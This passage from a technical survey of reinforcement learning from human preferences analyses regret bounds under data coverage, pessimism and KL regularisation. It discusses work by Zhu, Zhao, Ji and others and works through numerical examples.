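This rate is much slower than $d_R/n$. With $m=10$ and $s=2$ the exponent is $1/7$, so halving the squared error takes 128 times as many comparisons. Even for an infinitely smooth reward, the exponent only approaches $1/2$. The bound also grows at least like $A^{3/2}$ in the number of responses $A$, because the Laplacian's eigenvalues sum to 2 and $\lambda_2$ is therefore at most $2/(A-1)$. For open-ended text, $A$ is so large that the bound is uninformative. At $m=10$ and $s=2$ the theorem also prescribes a network width of about a million, while the networks in one of the paper's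 own ten-dimensional simulations were 64 wide.

The more useful part of the paper concerns how clear-cut the preferences are. Let $y^*$ be the best response to a prompt. Luo and colleagues assume that, for every other response $y'$ and every $t$ between 0 and $1/2$,

$$\Pr_x\Big(P(y^*\succ y'\mid x)-\tfrac12\le t\Big)\le c\,t^{\alpha/(1-\alpha)},\qquad 0<\alpha<1 .$$

At $\alpha=1/2$, the share of prompts on which the preference probability is within $t$ of $1/2$ is at most proportional to $t$. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, near-ties disappear. For a given $\alpha$, the regret of always choosing the response with the highest fitted reward is at most of order $(\text{squared error})^{1/(3-2\alpha)}$. Errors in the reward add regret only when they change which response ranks first, which is rare when one response is strongly preferred.

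Without the margin condition, Luo and colleagues have an exponent of $1/3$, but one can prove an exponent of $1/2$ with no assumption about margins. The regret on a prompt is at most the sum of the reward errors on the best response and the chosen one, so average regret is at most $\sqrt2$ times the square root of the squared error. The theorem improves on this elementary bound only for $\alpha>1/2$, though the gain can be large. At a squared error of 0.01, the elementary bound on regret is 0.14, while the theorem's exponent for $\alpha$ near 1 gives 0.01, ignoring constants.

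In simulations with two responses and 16,384 training comparisons, Luo and colleagues made 10% to 80% of the pairs ambiguous by replacing their preference probabilities with values between 0.4 and 0.6. As the share of ambiguous pairs rose, regret increased and varied more between runs. In a second simulation, regret fell and then rose as networks grew, and a wide range of network sizes performed close to the best.

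Clear preferences thus help in one part of the bound and hurt in another, because large gaps raise both $\alpha$ and $\kappa$. The benefit appears at smaller gaps than the harm. At a gap of 1, the better response wins 73% of the time, which is well above chance, and $\kappa$ is only 5.1. Increasing the gap from 5 to 10 adds less than one percentage point to the win rate but multiplies $\kappa$ by about 150.

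## From reward error to regret: data coverage and pessimism

A fitted reward can be accurate on the pairs that raters compared and still lead to a bad policy, because the policy can produce responses that rarely appear in those pairs. How much regret a reward error causes depends on which responses the data cover and on whether the method accounts for responses outside the data.

### Splitting the regret

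Let $\hat V(\pi)=\mathbb E_{x\sim\rho,\,y\sim\pi}[\hat r(x,y)]$ be the value of a policy under the fitted reward, and let $\hat\pi$ be the plug-in policy that maximises $\hat V$. Adding and subtracting terms gives

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\hat\pi)=\underbrace{V(\pi_{\text{opt}})-\hat V(\pi_{\text{opt}})}_{\text{best policy underrated}}+\underbrace{\hat V(\pi_{\text{opt}})-\hat V(\hat\pi)}_{\le 0}+\underbrace{\hat V(\hat\pi)-V(\hat\pi)}_{\text{learned policy overrated}}.$$

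The middle term is never positive, because $\hat\pi$ maximises $\hat V$. Regret is therefore at most the error on the best policy's responses plus the error on the learned policy's responses.

The error on the best policy is an ordinary estimation error with no systematic direction, because that policy does not depend on the labels. The learned policy is optimised for a high reward fitted to those labels, and a response can have a high fitted reward because it is good or because its error happens to be large and positive. Suppose 1,000 responses are equally good and their fitted rewards have independent normal errors with standard deviation $s$. The error on any response named in advance averages zero, but the error on the top-ranked response averages about $3.2s$.

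Coverage determines how large these errors can get. Let $\mu(y\mid x)$ be the probability that a response shown to raters for prompt $x$ is $y$. With $\mu$ in place of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, since the data may come from another model, the two coverage coefficients introduced earlier become

$$C^{\pi}=\sup_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)},\qquad C^{\Pi}=\sup_{\pi\in\Pi}C^{\pi}.$$

Single-policy concentrability requires $C^\pi$ to be finite for one good policy, usually $\pi_{\text{opt}}$, and all-policy concentrability requires $C^\Pi$ to be finite.

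To see where each is needed, let $e=\hat r-r^*$, shifted so that it averages zero under $\mu$ for each prompt. The shift moves error between the first and third terms of the split without changing their sum. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

$$\big|\mathbb E_{\pi}[e]\big|\le\sqrt{C^{\pi}}\,\sqrt{\mathbb E_{\mu}[e^2]},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \mathrm{Reg}(\hat\pi)\le\big(\sqrt{C^{\pi_{\text{opt}}}}+\sqrt{C^{\hat\pi}}\big)\sqrt{\mathbb E_{\mu}[e^2]}.$$

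If the two responses in a pair are independent draws from $\mu$, $\mathbb E_\mu[e^2]$ is half the mean squared error of the predicted reward gap, which shrinks like $d_R/n$ for linear rewards. But $C^{\hat\pi}$ depends on $\hat\pi$, which is unknown before fitting, so a guarantee for the plug-in policy that uses this inequality has to assume all-policy concentrability.

### One unlucky comparison

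A small example shows that this is more than a weakness of the proof. A prompt has three possible responses. Response A has reward 1, and responses B and C have reward 0. Raters compare A with C $n-1$ times and A with B once.

A's fitted reward is fixed at 0, and those of B and C can range from $-5$ to 5. B wins its only comparison with probability $\sigma(-1)\approx0.27$. If B wins, maximum likelihood raises its fitted reward to the limit of 5, because there is no other evidence about B. C's fitted reward settles near its correct value of $-1$. The plug-in policy then picks B and has regret 1, however large $n$ is, so its expected regret never falls below about 0.27.

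In the split, the error on the best policy is zero because A's reward is the fixed baseline, so the only error that contributes is the overestimate of B's reward by 6. A makes up half of the responses shown, so the policy that always gives A has coverage coefficient 2. B makes up $1/(2n)$ of them, so the policy that always gives B has coefficient $2n$, and its square root cancels the $1/\sqrt n$ improvement in the average reward error.

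The failure becomes nearly certain when there are many rare responses. If ten responses like B are each compared with A once, the probability that at least one of them wins is $1-0.73^{10}\approx0.96$. A language model can produce an enormous number of responses that appear at most once in the data.

Zhu and colleagues prove a similar result with four responses and three features, in which the best response never appears in the data. Raters compare two poor responses $n-1$ times, which is enough to estimate the weight of the feature that makes the best response good. The estimated weight of a second, harmful feature depends on a single comparison. When the rater prefers the worse response in that comparison, the plug-in policy picks a response with the harmful feature. The plug-in policy's expected regret is therefore at least 0.1 at every $n$, while a pessimistic policy's regret falls like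 $1/\sqrt n$. The data need to cover the features of the best response, which they can do without containing the response.

A KL penalty does not reliably prevent this failure. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, study a three-response problem in which the best response makes up more than half of the data. With probability at least $1/(e(1+e))$, about 10%, DPO has regret above 0.15 against the best policy in its class, for every $\beta$ and every dataset size of at least two comparisons. This happens because the penalty measures distance from the initial model, which may not resemble the data. If the initial model gives A, B and C equal probability, the penalty for moving to B is the same as for moving to A.

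Zhu and colleagues offered their theory as a rationale for the KL penalty in InstructGPT, arguing that the penalty keeps the policy within the region the data cover. The argument holds only if the responses in the data come from the initial model, which a public dataset does not guarantee.

### Choosing by a lower estimate

Pessimistic maximum likelihood removes the dangerous term by changing the policy's objective. It collects every reward function that is reasonably consistent with the labels and scores each policy by its lowest value under any of them.

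In the three-response example, the rewards whose log-likelihood is within 3 of the maximum form a confidence set, which for two unknown rewards has roughly 95% coverage in large samples. If $n=1{,}000$, A won 73% of its comparisons with C, and B won its one comparison with A, the 999 comparisons between A and C restrict the gap between their rewards to about 0.8 to 1.2. The single comparison between B and A restricts their gap much less. If B's true reward is 1 below A's, B had a 27% chance of winning, so the true gap lowers the log-likelihood by only 1.3 and stays in the set. The set also includes rewards that put B as much as about 3 below A.

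Because comparisons determine only differences, "lower estimate" means lower relative to some baseline, and the choice of baseline matters.

| Response | True reward | Fitted reward (A fixed at 0) | Lower estimate relative to A | Lower estimate relative to C | Lower estimate relative to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | −5 |
| B | 0 | 5 | −3.0 | −2.0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | −1 | −1.2 | 0 | −6.2 |
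| Choice | | B | A | A | B |

Pessimism picks A when the baseline is A or C. It picks B when the baseline is B, because the labels are consistent with every alternative being worse than B. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as the baseline, here A's.

For linear rewards, Zhu and colleagues build the confidence set from the parameter error bound of the previous section. Let $f_n$ be the square root of that bound's right-hand side, write $v$ for the baseline feature vector, and let $\bar\phi(\pi)$ be the average feature vector of policy $\pi$'s responses. The lowest value of $\pi$ over the set has a closed form, apart from the norm limit on the weights:

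$$\hat V_{\text{low}}(\pi)=\big(\bar\phi(\pi)-v\big)^{\top}\hat\omega-f_n\,\big\|(\Sigma_{\mathcal D}+\lambda I)^{-1/2}\big(\bar\phi(\pi)-v\big)\big\|_2 .$$

The first term is the plug-in value. The second is a penalty that grows when a policy's average features point in a direction that few comparisons cover. The pessimistic policy maximises the first term minus the second.

Now repeat the three-term split with $\hat V_{\text{low}}$ in place of $\hat V$, measuring true values from the same baseline. With probability at least $1-\delta$ the true reward lies in the confidence set, so $\hat V_{\text{low}}$ never exceeds the true value of any policy, and the overrating term is at most zero. The middle term is again at most zero. Only the error on the best policy remains, and it is at most twice the penalty there. Up to the constant $C$,

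$$\mathrm{Reg}(\hat\pi)\le C\sqrt{\kappa^2\,\frac{d_R+\log(1/\delta)}{n}+\lambda F^2}\;\cdot\;\big\|(\Sigma_{\mathcal D}+\lambda I)^{-1/2}\big(\bar\phi(\pi_{\text{opt}})-v\big)\big\|_2 .$$

The last factor, denoted $C_{\text{lin}}$, is a single-policy coverage coefficient measured in feature space. The same bound holds if any other policy replaces $\pi_{\text{opt}}$ on both sides, so if the data cover the best policy badly, the learned policy still competes with the best policy that the data cover well.

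No method can improve on the order of this bound over all problems with a given $C_{\text{lin}}$. Zhu and colleagues show that for $d_R>6$, $C_{\text{lin}}\ge2$ and $n$ at least a constant times $d_RC_{\text{lin}}^2$, every method has regret of at least a constant times

$$C_{\text{lin}}\sqrt{d_R/n}$$

on some problem. Their construction uses $d_R/3$ unrelated prompts. For each prompt, one response is either slightly better or slightly worse than a rival, by a gap $\Delta$, and only a share $2/C_{\text{lin}}^2$ of the prompt's comparisons involve it. Telling the two cases apart takes about $1/\Delta^2$ of those rare comparisons. Gaps smaller than about $C_{\text{lin}}\sqrt{d_R/n}$ therefore go undetected. The lower bound matches in $n$, $d_R$ and $C_{\text{lin}}$ but does not contain $\kappa$, so it leaves open whether the curvature factor in the upper bound is necessary.

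With $d_R=4{,}096$ and $C_{\text{lin}}=2$, reaching a regret of 0.1 takes about 1.6 million comparisons, ignoring constants and $\kappa$. Pessimism keeps poor coverage elsewhere from ruining the policy, but a few thousand comparisons are still too few to determine thousands of weights.

Pessimism also doesn't help a good response that is rare in the data, because it gives rare responses low estimates whether they are good or bad. Rashidinejad and Tian describe an initial model that is already the best in its class, paired with a dataset in which the best response is rare. If that response loses by chance, preference training lowers its probability and makes the model worse. They prove that DPO in this setting has regret above 0.1 with probability at least about 10%.

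### General reward classes

*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* extends the guarantee beyond linear rewards with an algorithm called FREEHAND. Its confidence set $\mathcal R(\mathcal D)$ contains every reward in the class whose log-likelihood is within $\zeta$ of the maximum, as in the three-response example. The policy then solves

$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\min_{r\in\mathcal R(\mathcal D)}\Big(\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\mathbb E_{y\sim b}[r(y)]\Big),$$

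where $b$ is a baseline distribution over responses and prompts are left out of the notation.

The coverage coefficient depends on the reward class. For a candidate reward $r$, let $\Delta_r(y,y')=[r^*(y)-r^*(y')]-[r(y)-r(y')]$ be its error on the gap between two responses. Then

$$C_r(\pi)=\max\left\{0,\;\sup_{r}\frac{\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi,\,y'\sim b}\,[\Delta_r(y,y')]}{\sqrt{\mathbb E_{y\sim\mu_0,\,y'\sim\mu_1}\,[\Delta_r(y,y')^2]}}\right\},$$

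where $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ are the distributions of the first and second response in each pair. The numerator is how much a wrong reward can underrate $\pi$ relative to the baseline. The denominator is how visible the same mistake is in the data. The coefficient is large only if some reward in the class is badly wrong about $\pi$ and yet nearly right on the compared pairs.

If the true reward is in the class and $\zeta$ is a suitable constant times $\log(N_{\mathcal R}(1/n)/\delta)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the regret against any target policy $\pi$ is at most

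$$\sqrt{\frac{c\,C_r(\pi)^2\,\kappa^2\,\log\big(N_{\mathcal R}(1/n)/\delta\big)}{n}} .$$

For linear rewards, this recovers Zhu and colleagues' bound up to logarithmic factors. If the target is the baseline, the coefficient is zero, so the learned policy is at least as good as the baseline with high probability. This is a reason to choose $b=\mu_1$, because the guarantee then says that training does no worse than the second responses in the data. It also explains the last column of the table, where B is the baseline and picking B satisfies the guarantee.

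When $b=\mu_1$, $C_r(\pi)$ is at most the square root of the largest ratio $\pi(y)/\mu_0(y)$, and it can be far smaller, especially for long text. If each token of a 100-token response has probability one half under the data distribution, a policy that always gives this response has a density ratio of $2^{100}$, about $10^{30}$, so even single-policy concentrability is useless when measured by density ratios. $C_r(\pi)$ stays moderate if similar responses appear in the data and every candidate reward must assign similar values to similar responses.

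### Replacing the confidence set with an adversary

The linear confidence set is an ellipsoid, and its least favourable reward has a formula that involves one $d_R\times d_R$ matrix. For a neural network, the set consists of all weight settings whose loss is close to the minimum. Nobody has a usable description of this set, and FREEHAND has to search it again for each policy it considers. The FREEHAND analysis calls this step computationally hard and suggests turning the constraint into a penalty. The problem also arises outside preference learning. *Provably Efficient Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2023), on training agents to reach stated goals, makes the same point about measuring uncertainty in nonlinear models.

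Ji, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play with Adversarial Critic*, turn pessimism into a game between the policy and a critic, a reward model that tries to make the current policy look bad. Their method, SPAC, needs a reward whose average over the current policy's responses is a lower estimate. This is a weaker requirement than a lower estimate for every response separately. At step $t$ the critic solves

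$$f_t=\arg\min_f\;\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n\big[f(x_j,y_j)-f(x_j,y_j')\big]+\lambda\,\mathcal E_{\mathcal D}(f),$$

where $y_j$ is a fresh response from the current policy $\pi_t$, $y_j'$ is a response from the reference policy, and $\mathcal E_{\mathcal D}$ is the usual negative log-likelihood of the labels. The weight $\lambda$ here is unrelated to the $\lambda$ in the linear bound. The policy then moves towards responses that the critic still rates highly: $\pi_{t+1}\propto\pi_t\,e^{f_t/\eta}$, with $\eta$ a step-size parameter.

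The three-response example shows the effect of $\lambda$. In theory, $\lambda$ should grow like $\sqrt n$, so take $n=10{,}000$ and $\lambda=100$. If the policy moves to B, the critic can lower B's reward by 10. This contradicts the one label in B's favour, which adds only about 0.05 to the critic's loss, so the critic lowers the reward and the policy moves back away from B. If the policy moves to A, the critic would have to contradict thousands of labels to close the gap of 1 between A and C. That would add about 11 to its loss and gain it at most 1, so A keeps its advantage.

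Computing this critic would still require training a new reward model at every step. SPAC avoids this with the inversion behind DPO. The policy update implies $f_t=\eta\log(\pi_{t+1}/\pi_t)$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt, so one loss can train the next policy directly. One part of this loss is the DPO loss with $\pi_t$ as the reference. The other part lowers the probability of the policy's new responses relative to those in the dataset. SPAC therefore needs new responses but no new labels. Other direct methods, such as χPO, build pessimism into the loss without generating new responses.

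For a finite policy class, rewards bounded by $R$ and $T$ steps, the regret is at most of order

$$(\mathfrak C\,\kappa+R)\sqrt{\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}+R\sqrt{\frac{c_{\text{KL}}}{T}},$$

where $\mathfrak C$ is a reward-class coverage coefficient for the optimal policy, similar to $C_r$, and $c_{\text{KL}}$ is the KL divergence from the optimal policy to the initial one. The optimisation term is easy to overlook. If the optimal policy always gives one 100-token response and the initial model gives each token probability one half, $c_{\text{KL}}$ is about 69. With $R=1$, bringing the second term down to 0.1 takes about 6,900 steps, ignoring constants.

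Ji, Kulkarni and colleagues ran three steps, starting from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and using about 60,000 comparisons that GPT-4 had labelled. They set $\lambda=1$ because the theoretical value made training unstable, and passed the critic's term through a log-sigmoid to limit its size. The average score on six benchmarks rose from 60.10 to 64.47, compared with 61.95 for DPO. This is encouraging for the practical algorithm but weak evidence for the theorem, because the experiment used one random seed, measured benchmark accuracy instead of reward, and did not vary coverage.

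### Preferences between whole trajectories

Some tasks unfold over many steps, and raters see only the finished attempts. A trajectory $\tau=(s_1,a_1,\dots,s_H,a_H)$ lists the situation (state) and the decision (action) at each of $H$ steps. Its return is the sum of $H$ hidden rewards, each between 0 and 1, and raters compare returns according to the Bradley–Terry model. One can measure coverage by whole trajectories or by single steps:

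$$C_{\text{tr}}=\sup_\tau\frac{d^{\pi}(\tau)}{d^{\mu}(\tau)},\qquad C_{sa}(\pi)=\max_h\,\sup_{s,a}\frac{d^{\pi}_h(s,a)}{d^{\mu}_h(s,a)},$$

where $d^\pi(\tau)$ is the probability of the trajectory under $\pi$ and $d^\pi_h(s,a)$ is the probability of being in state $s$ and taking action $a$ at step $h$. The whole-trajectory coefficient can be as large as the per-step coefficient to the power $H$. A harmless 2 per step becomes about a million over 20 steps.

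Per-step coverage is not enough in general. The FREEHAND analysis shows that when the two trajectories in a pair come from general distributions $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$, there are problems with bounded per-step coverage on which every method has constant regret, however many comparisons it gets.

A two-step example shows how this can happen. At each step the options are L and R, and every trajectory in the data is either LR or RL. Both options appear half the time at both steps, so per-step coverage is excellent. But comparing LR with RL shows only whether L's advantage at step one exceeds its advantage at step two. The two trajectories tie whether L is better by ½ at both steps or R is, so the labels cannot show whether LL or RR is best.

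A dataset like this cannot come from a single policy that picks each action from the current state alone, unless the state records earlier choices. Such a policy would also produce LL and RR. In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), Ren and Xie assume that both trajectories in every pair are independent draws from one such behaviour policy, and they obtain a guarantee with per-step coverage. Up to logarithms and constants of the preference model, their regret bound is

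$$H^2\sqrt{\frac{C_{sa}(\pi^*)}{n}},$$

where $\pi^*$ is the best policy in the class. Their algorithm, like SPAC, alternates between a pessimistic critic and an exponential policy update. The critic fits the hidden per-step rewards to the preferences by logistic regression and must also keep its value estimates consistent from one step to the next. The bound assumes that the reward class contains the true rewards and that the value class is rich enough to represent these one-step updates.

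With $C_{sa}=2$, the bound guarantees regret of at most 10% of the maximum return, $H$, after about 20,000 comparisons when $H=10$ and about 2 million when $H=100$, ignoring constants. For datasets that give each trajectory a numerical score, Ren and Xie prove that the $H^2/\sqrt n$ dependence is unavoidable, even when each action has a predictable effect and $C_{sa}$ is at most 2. When the data include a reward for every step, the known lower bound on the number of trajectories grows like $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ instead of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$.

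The constants of the preference model depend on how flat the logistic curve gets over returns from 0 to $H$. At a return gap of 10, the curvature factor $\kappa$ is already 22,000, so unless the preference scale shrinks as the horizon grows, these constants may increase the regret bound more than the factor $H^2$ does.

The result is also of limited use for language models. When a model writes text token by token, the state is the prompt plus everything written so far. The state and action at the last step therefore contain the entire response, and $C_{sa}$ equals $C_{\text{tr}}$. The per-step coefficient $C_{sa}$ can be smaller only when different histories lead to the same state, as when a robot can reach one position by several routes.

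## How the KL penalty changes the rate

None of the regret bounds in the previous section shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt n$, with or without pessimism. Regularised regret at a fixed temperature $\beta$ can shrink like $1/n$, even with the same comparisons and the same fitted reward. This is because regularised regret is proportional to the square of the reward error once that error is small compared with $\beta$, while regret without the penalty can be proportional to the error itself.

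### Why the cost is quadratic

Suppose two responses differ in true reward by 0.01 and the fitted gap is off by slightly more than that. A policy that always gives the top-ranked response may then choose the worse one and lose 0.01. The error in a fitted gap shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, so for any $n$ there are problems where the true gap is about that size and the data cannot determine which response is better. The regret on those problems is also of order $1/\sqrt n$.

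With a KL penalty of $\beta=1$ and a reference policy that gives both responses equally often, the optimal policy gives each about half the time. An error of 0.01 in the fitted gap moves these probabilities by about 0.0025 and lowers the penalised objective by about 0.0000125. The drop is this small because the objective is flat at its maximum.

For the general proof, fix a prompt and let $\Delta=\hat r-r^*$ be the reward error. By the closed form, the plug-in policy is $\hat\pi\propto\pi^*_\beta\,e^{\Delta/\beta}$. Join the two policies by the path $\pi_t\propto\pi^*_\beta\,e^{t\Delta/\beta}$, which starts at $\pi^*_\beta$ and reaches $\hat\pi$ at $t=1$. Let $A(t)=\log\mathbb E_{\pi^*_\beta}[e^{t\Delta/\beta}]$. Its first derivative is the mean of $\Delta/\beta$ under $\pi_t$, and its second derivative is the variance. Therefore

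$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\Vert\pi^*_\beta)=A'(1)-A(1)=\int_0^1 t\,A''(t)\,dt,$$

and since regularised regret is $\beta$ times this divergence,

$$\mathrm{Reg}_\beta(\hat\pi)=\frac1\beta\int_0^1 t\,\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_t}(\Delta)\,dt\;\le\;\frac{1}{2\beta}\max_{0\le t\le1}\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_t}(\Delta).$$

The argument extends to several prompts by averaging both sides over them. If the squared error under the policies $\pi_t$ is of order $d_R/n$, the regularised regret is of order $d_R/(\beta n)$. Adding a constant to every response's error leaves the variance unchanged, so the argument suits comparison data, which determine only the differences in reward between responses.

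Zhao and colleagues introduced a version of this argument in 2024, using the mean value theorem instead of the integral. Earlier analyses started from the three-term split in the previous section and bounded the reward error separately on the optimal policy's responses and on the learned policy's. Each error is of order $1/\sqrt n$, but with a penalty the two policies are almost the same, so the errors nearly cancel. Nika and colleagues obtain a $1/n$ rate for DPO, so the fast rate is not limited to two-stage RLHF.

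The quadratic bound helps only when reward errors are small compared with $\beta$. Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, has a lower bound that shows the transition. Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and differ by a gap $g$, and the data cannot show which is better. Whatever policy the learner picks, its regularised regrets in the two possible cases add up to at least

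$$2\beta\log\cosh\!\Big(\frac{g}{2\beta}\Big)\approx\begin{cases}g^2/(4\beta)&\text{for }g\ll\beta,\\ g&\text{for }g\gg\beta.\end{cases}$$

The largest reward gap that $n$ comparisons can fail to detect is of order $1/\sqrt n$, so the loss shrinks at the rate $1/\sqrt n$ until the reward error falls below $\beta$, and at the rate $1/(\beta n)$ after that. With $d_R=4{,}096$ and $\beta=0.1$, reaching the faster rate takes about 410,000 comparisons, ignoring constants and the curvature factor. A developer with a few thousand comparisons still gets the $1/\sqrt n$ rate.

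Zhao and colleagues prove a matching limit on all methods. For $\beta<1/4$ and a tolerated regret $\varepsilon<1/256$, there are problems that require at least a constant times

$$\min\left\{\frac{\log N_{\mathcal R}}{\beta\varepsilon},\;\frac{\log N_{\mathcal R}}{\varepsilon^2}\right\}$$

samples. This holds for comparisons and also for numerical rewards, where each response in the data comes with a noisy score.

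### Which responses the data must cover

The proof requires the reward error to be small under every $\pi_t$, but fitting controls it only under the data distribution. The 2024 paper by Zhao and colleagues bounds the first error in terms of the second using the coefficient $D^2$, the worst-case disagreement ratio from the opening section. For comparisons, they allow the two rewards to differ by a constant on each prompt. With a fixed dataset, this gives a plug-in bound of order $D^2\log N_{\mathcal R}/(\beta n)$, times a factor exponential in the reward range when the data are comparisons.

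Their own algorithm does better by asking raters for labels twice. The initial labels, on responses from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, make the fitted reward accurate to within $\beta$ everywhere. The resulting policy then gives each response roughly the same probability as the optimum does, so new labels on its responses measure the errors that matter. The number of labels is of order

$$\left(\frac{D^2}{\beta^2}+\frac{1}{\beta\varepsilon}\right)\log N_{\mathcal R},$$

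again with an exponential factor for comparisons. With $D^2=100$, $\beta=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the bracket is 11,000, compared with 100,000 for a single fixed dataset. A developer who cannot go back to the raters does not get this saving.

Zhao and colleagues also give a version that requires coverage only for policies whose KL divergence from the reference policy is at most $2B/\beta$, where $B$ is the largest possible reward. For long text, this requirement is barely weaker than coverage for all policies. For example, suppose a policy samples from the reference 99% of the time and otherwise always gives the same response, which has probability $10^{-30}$ under the reference. Its KL divergence is only 0.6, but its density ratio for that response is $10^{28}$.

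Such policies can never be optimal under the penalty, though. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* builds on the cap from the opening section: for rewards between 0 and 1, no $\pi_r$ gives a response more than $e^{1/\beta}$ times its reference probability. An error that is small on average under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is therefore small under every $\pi_t$, up to an exponential factor. "Greedy sampling" is the paper's name for the plug-in method. Its guarantee covers comparisons, and regularised regret is at most $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ once

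$$n\ge\frac{6}{\beta\varepsilon}\,e^{1+2/\beta}\,C\log\frac{N_{\mathcal R}}{\delta},$$

where $C$ measures how well the compared pairs cover pairs drawn from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and equals 1 if that is where they came from. The method needs no confidence set and no assumption about how well the data cover the optimum.

With $C=1$, $\log(N_{\mathcal R}/\delta)=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the theorem requires about 120,000 comparisons at $\beta=1$ and about 80 trillion at $\beta=0.1$. Large temperatures make the bound usable, but they also limit how much training can reduce the regularised regret. Setting $\hat r=0$ in the variance formula shows that the reference policy already has regularised regret of at most $1/(8\beta)$, which is 0.125 at $\beta=1$.

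Part of the exponential factor is an artifact of the proof. The variance of $\Delta$ is its smallest mean squared distance from any constant, so $\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_t}(\Delta)\le e^{1/\beta}\,\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(\Delta)$, which halves the exponent. The paper leaves open whether any exponential factor is necessary. Its simulations do not help answer this because they use $\beta=1$ and an online learner.

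*Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (Liu, 2026) shows that, with numerical rewards and data from the reference policy, the plug-in method can lose a constant fraction of the maximum reward when $\beta$ is below about $1/\log n$, even if the data cover the optimum well. A response with reference probability $1/n$ appears about once in $n$ samples, and a score that is high by chance can multiply its probability by as much as $e^{1/\beta}$, which exceeds $n$ at these temperatures. For 10,000 samples, the threshold is around 0.11, up to a constant. The paper's example has nearly as many rare responses as samples, each with its own reward, so $\log N_{\mathcal R}/n$ is not small. The example therefore leaves open what happens for a small reward class.

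### What pessimism adds

Pessimism removes both the exponential factor and the need to cover every policy. Suppose the fitted reward is a lower estimate, so $\Delta\le0$ for every response. Moving along the path from $\pi^*_\beta$ to $\hat\pi$ then shifts probability towards responses with smaller errors. Hence $\mathbb E_{\pi_t}[\Delta^2]\le\mathbb E_{\pi^*_\beta}[\Delta^2]$ for every $t$, and

$$\mathrm{Reg}_\beta(\hat\pi)\le\frac{1}{2\beta}\,\mathbb E_{\pi^*_\beta}[\Delta^2].$$

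Only errors on the optimal policy's responses matter. If the pessimistic estimate is far too low for some other response, the policy gives that response less often, which does little harm.

Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, prove the $1/n$ rate under single-policy concentrability. Their algorithm subtracts an uncertainty penalty from the fitted reward and puts the result into the closed form. Its regularised regret is of order $D^2_{\pi^*}\log N_{\mathcal R}/(\beta n)$, where $D^2_{\pi^*}$ averages the disagreement ratio behind $D^2$ over the optimum's responses instead of taking the worst response. They also show that, on some problems, every method has regret of at least order $C^{\pi^*}\log N_{\mathcal R}/(\beta n)$. The bounds match in $n$ and $\beta$ but not fully in coverage, because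 the two coefficients can differ by as much as the number of prompt–response pairs. The main theorems assume numerical rewards, and an extension gives the same rate for Bradley–Terry comparisons.

The same paper finds that the regret bound needs no coverage coefficient under some other penalties. An $f$-divergence penalises the average of $f(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ under the reference policy, and KL is the case $f(x)=x\log x$. If $f$ is strongly convex, meaning its curvature is at least some $\alpha>0$, the plug-in method has regularised regret of order $\log N_{\mathcal R}/(\alpha\beta n)$. Under such a penalty, a reward error changes a response's probability in proportion to its reference probability, so errors on responses that are rare under the reference policy add little regret. Under KL, the change is proportional to the response's current probability, which may be much larger than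 its reference probability. The comparison needs some care because changing the penalty also changes the target policy.

### Exact rates, forward KL and several decisions

Ji and colleagues settle the case where every response has its own unrelated reward. With $S$ prompts, $A$ responses and numerical rewards, the best achievable regularised regret is, up to logarithms,

$$\min\left\{\frac{SAC^{\pi^*}}{\beta n},\;\sqrt{\frac{SAC^{\pi^*}}{n}}\right\},$$

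and a pessimistic method attains it. For one prompt, ten responses, $C^{\pi^*}=5$ and 5,000 samples, this is 0.01 at $\beta=1$ and 0.1 at $\beta=0.1$. For the same coverage coefficient, lowering the temperature further does not raise it.

Some training methods penalise the forward divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\Vert\pi)$, which grows when the policy puts little probability on responses that the reference policy gives. The optimal policy is then $\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}/(\lambda-r)$, with $\lambda$ chosen for each prompt so that the probabilities sum to one. For two responses that are equally likely under the reference policy, with rewards 1 and 0 and $\beta=0.1$, this policy gives the worse response a probability of about 5%, compared with less than 0.01% under the usual penalty. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability*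 proves a $1/n$ rate for a pessimistic method with numerical rewards. The paper cites only a $1/\sqrt n$ rate for forward KL with comparisons.

*Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (Hao, Jiang and Qiu, 2026) studies tasks with $H$ successive decisions and a numerical reward at each step. It shows that a plug-in form of Q-learning, which updates its value estimates one observation at a time, reaches the $1/n$ rate with a factor of $e^{H(H+1)/\beta}$, or about $6\times10^{47}$ when $H=10$ and $\beta=1$. A pessimistic version replaces the exponential factor with a power of $H$.

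Liu reduces the dependence on $H$ to $H^3$ for offline data with $\beta\ge1.4H$ and proves that no method can do better. That temperature exceeds the largest possible total reward, so the result applies to training with a very strong KL penalty. If the learner can instead sample every situation and action equally often, Liu shows that the plug-in method achieves the $H^3$ rate at any temperature, with no exponential factor. The exponential factor in the offline bound for Q-learning therefore comes at least partly from uneven coverage.

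The table gives orders of magnitude and omits logarithmic factors in $n$. $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of prompts and responses, or of states and actions when there are several decisions.

| Analysis | Method | Upper bound on regularised regret | Lower bound | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
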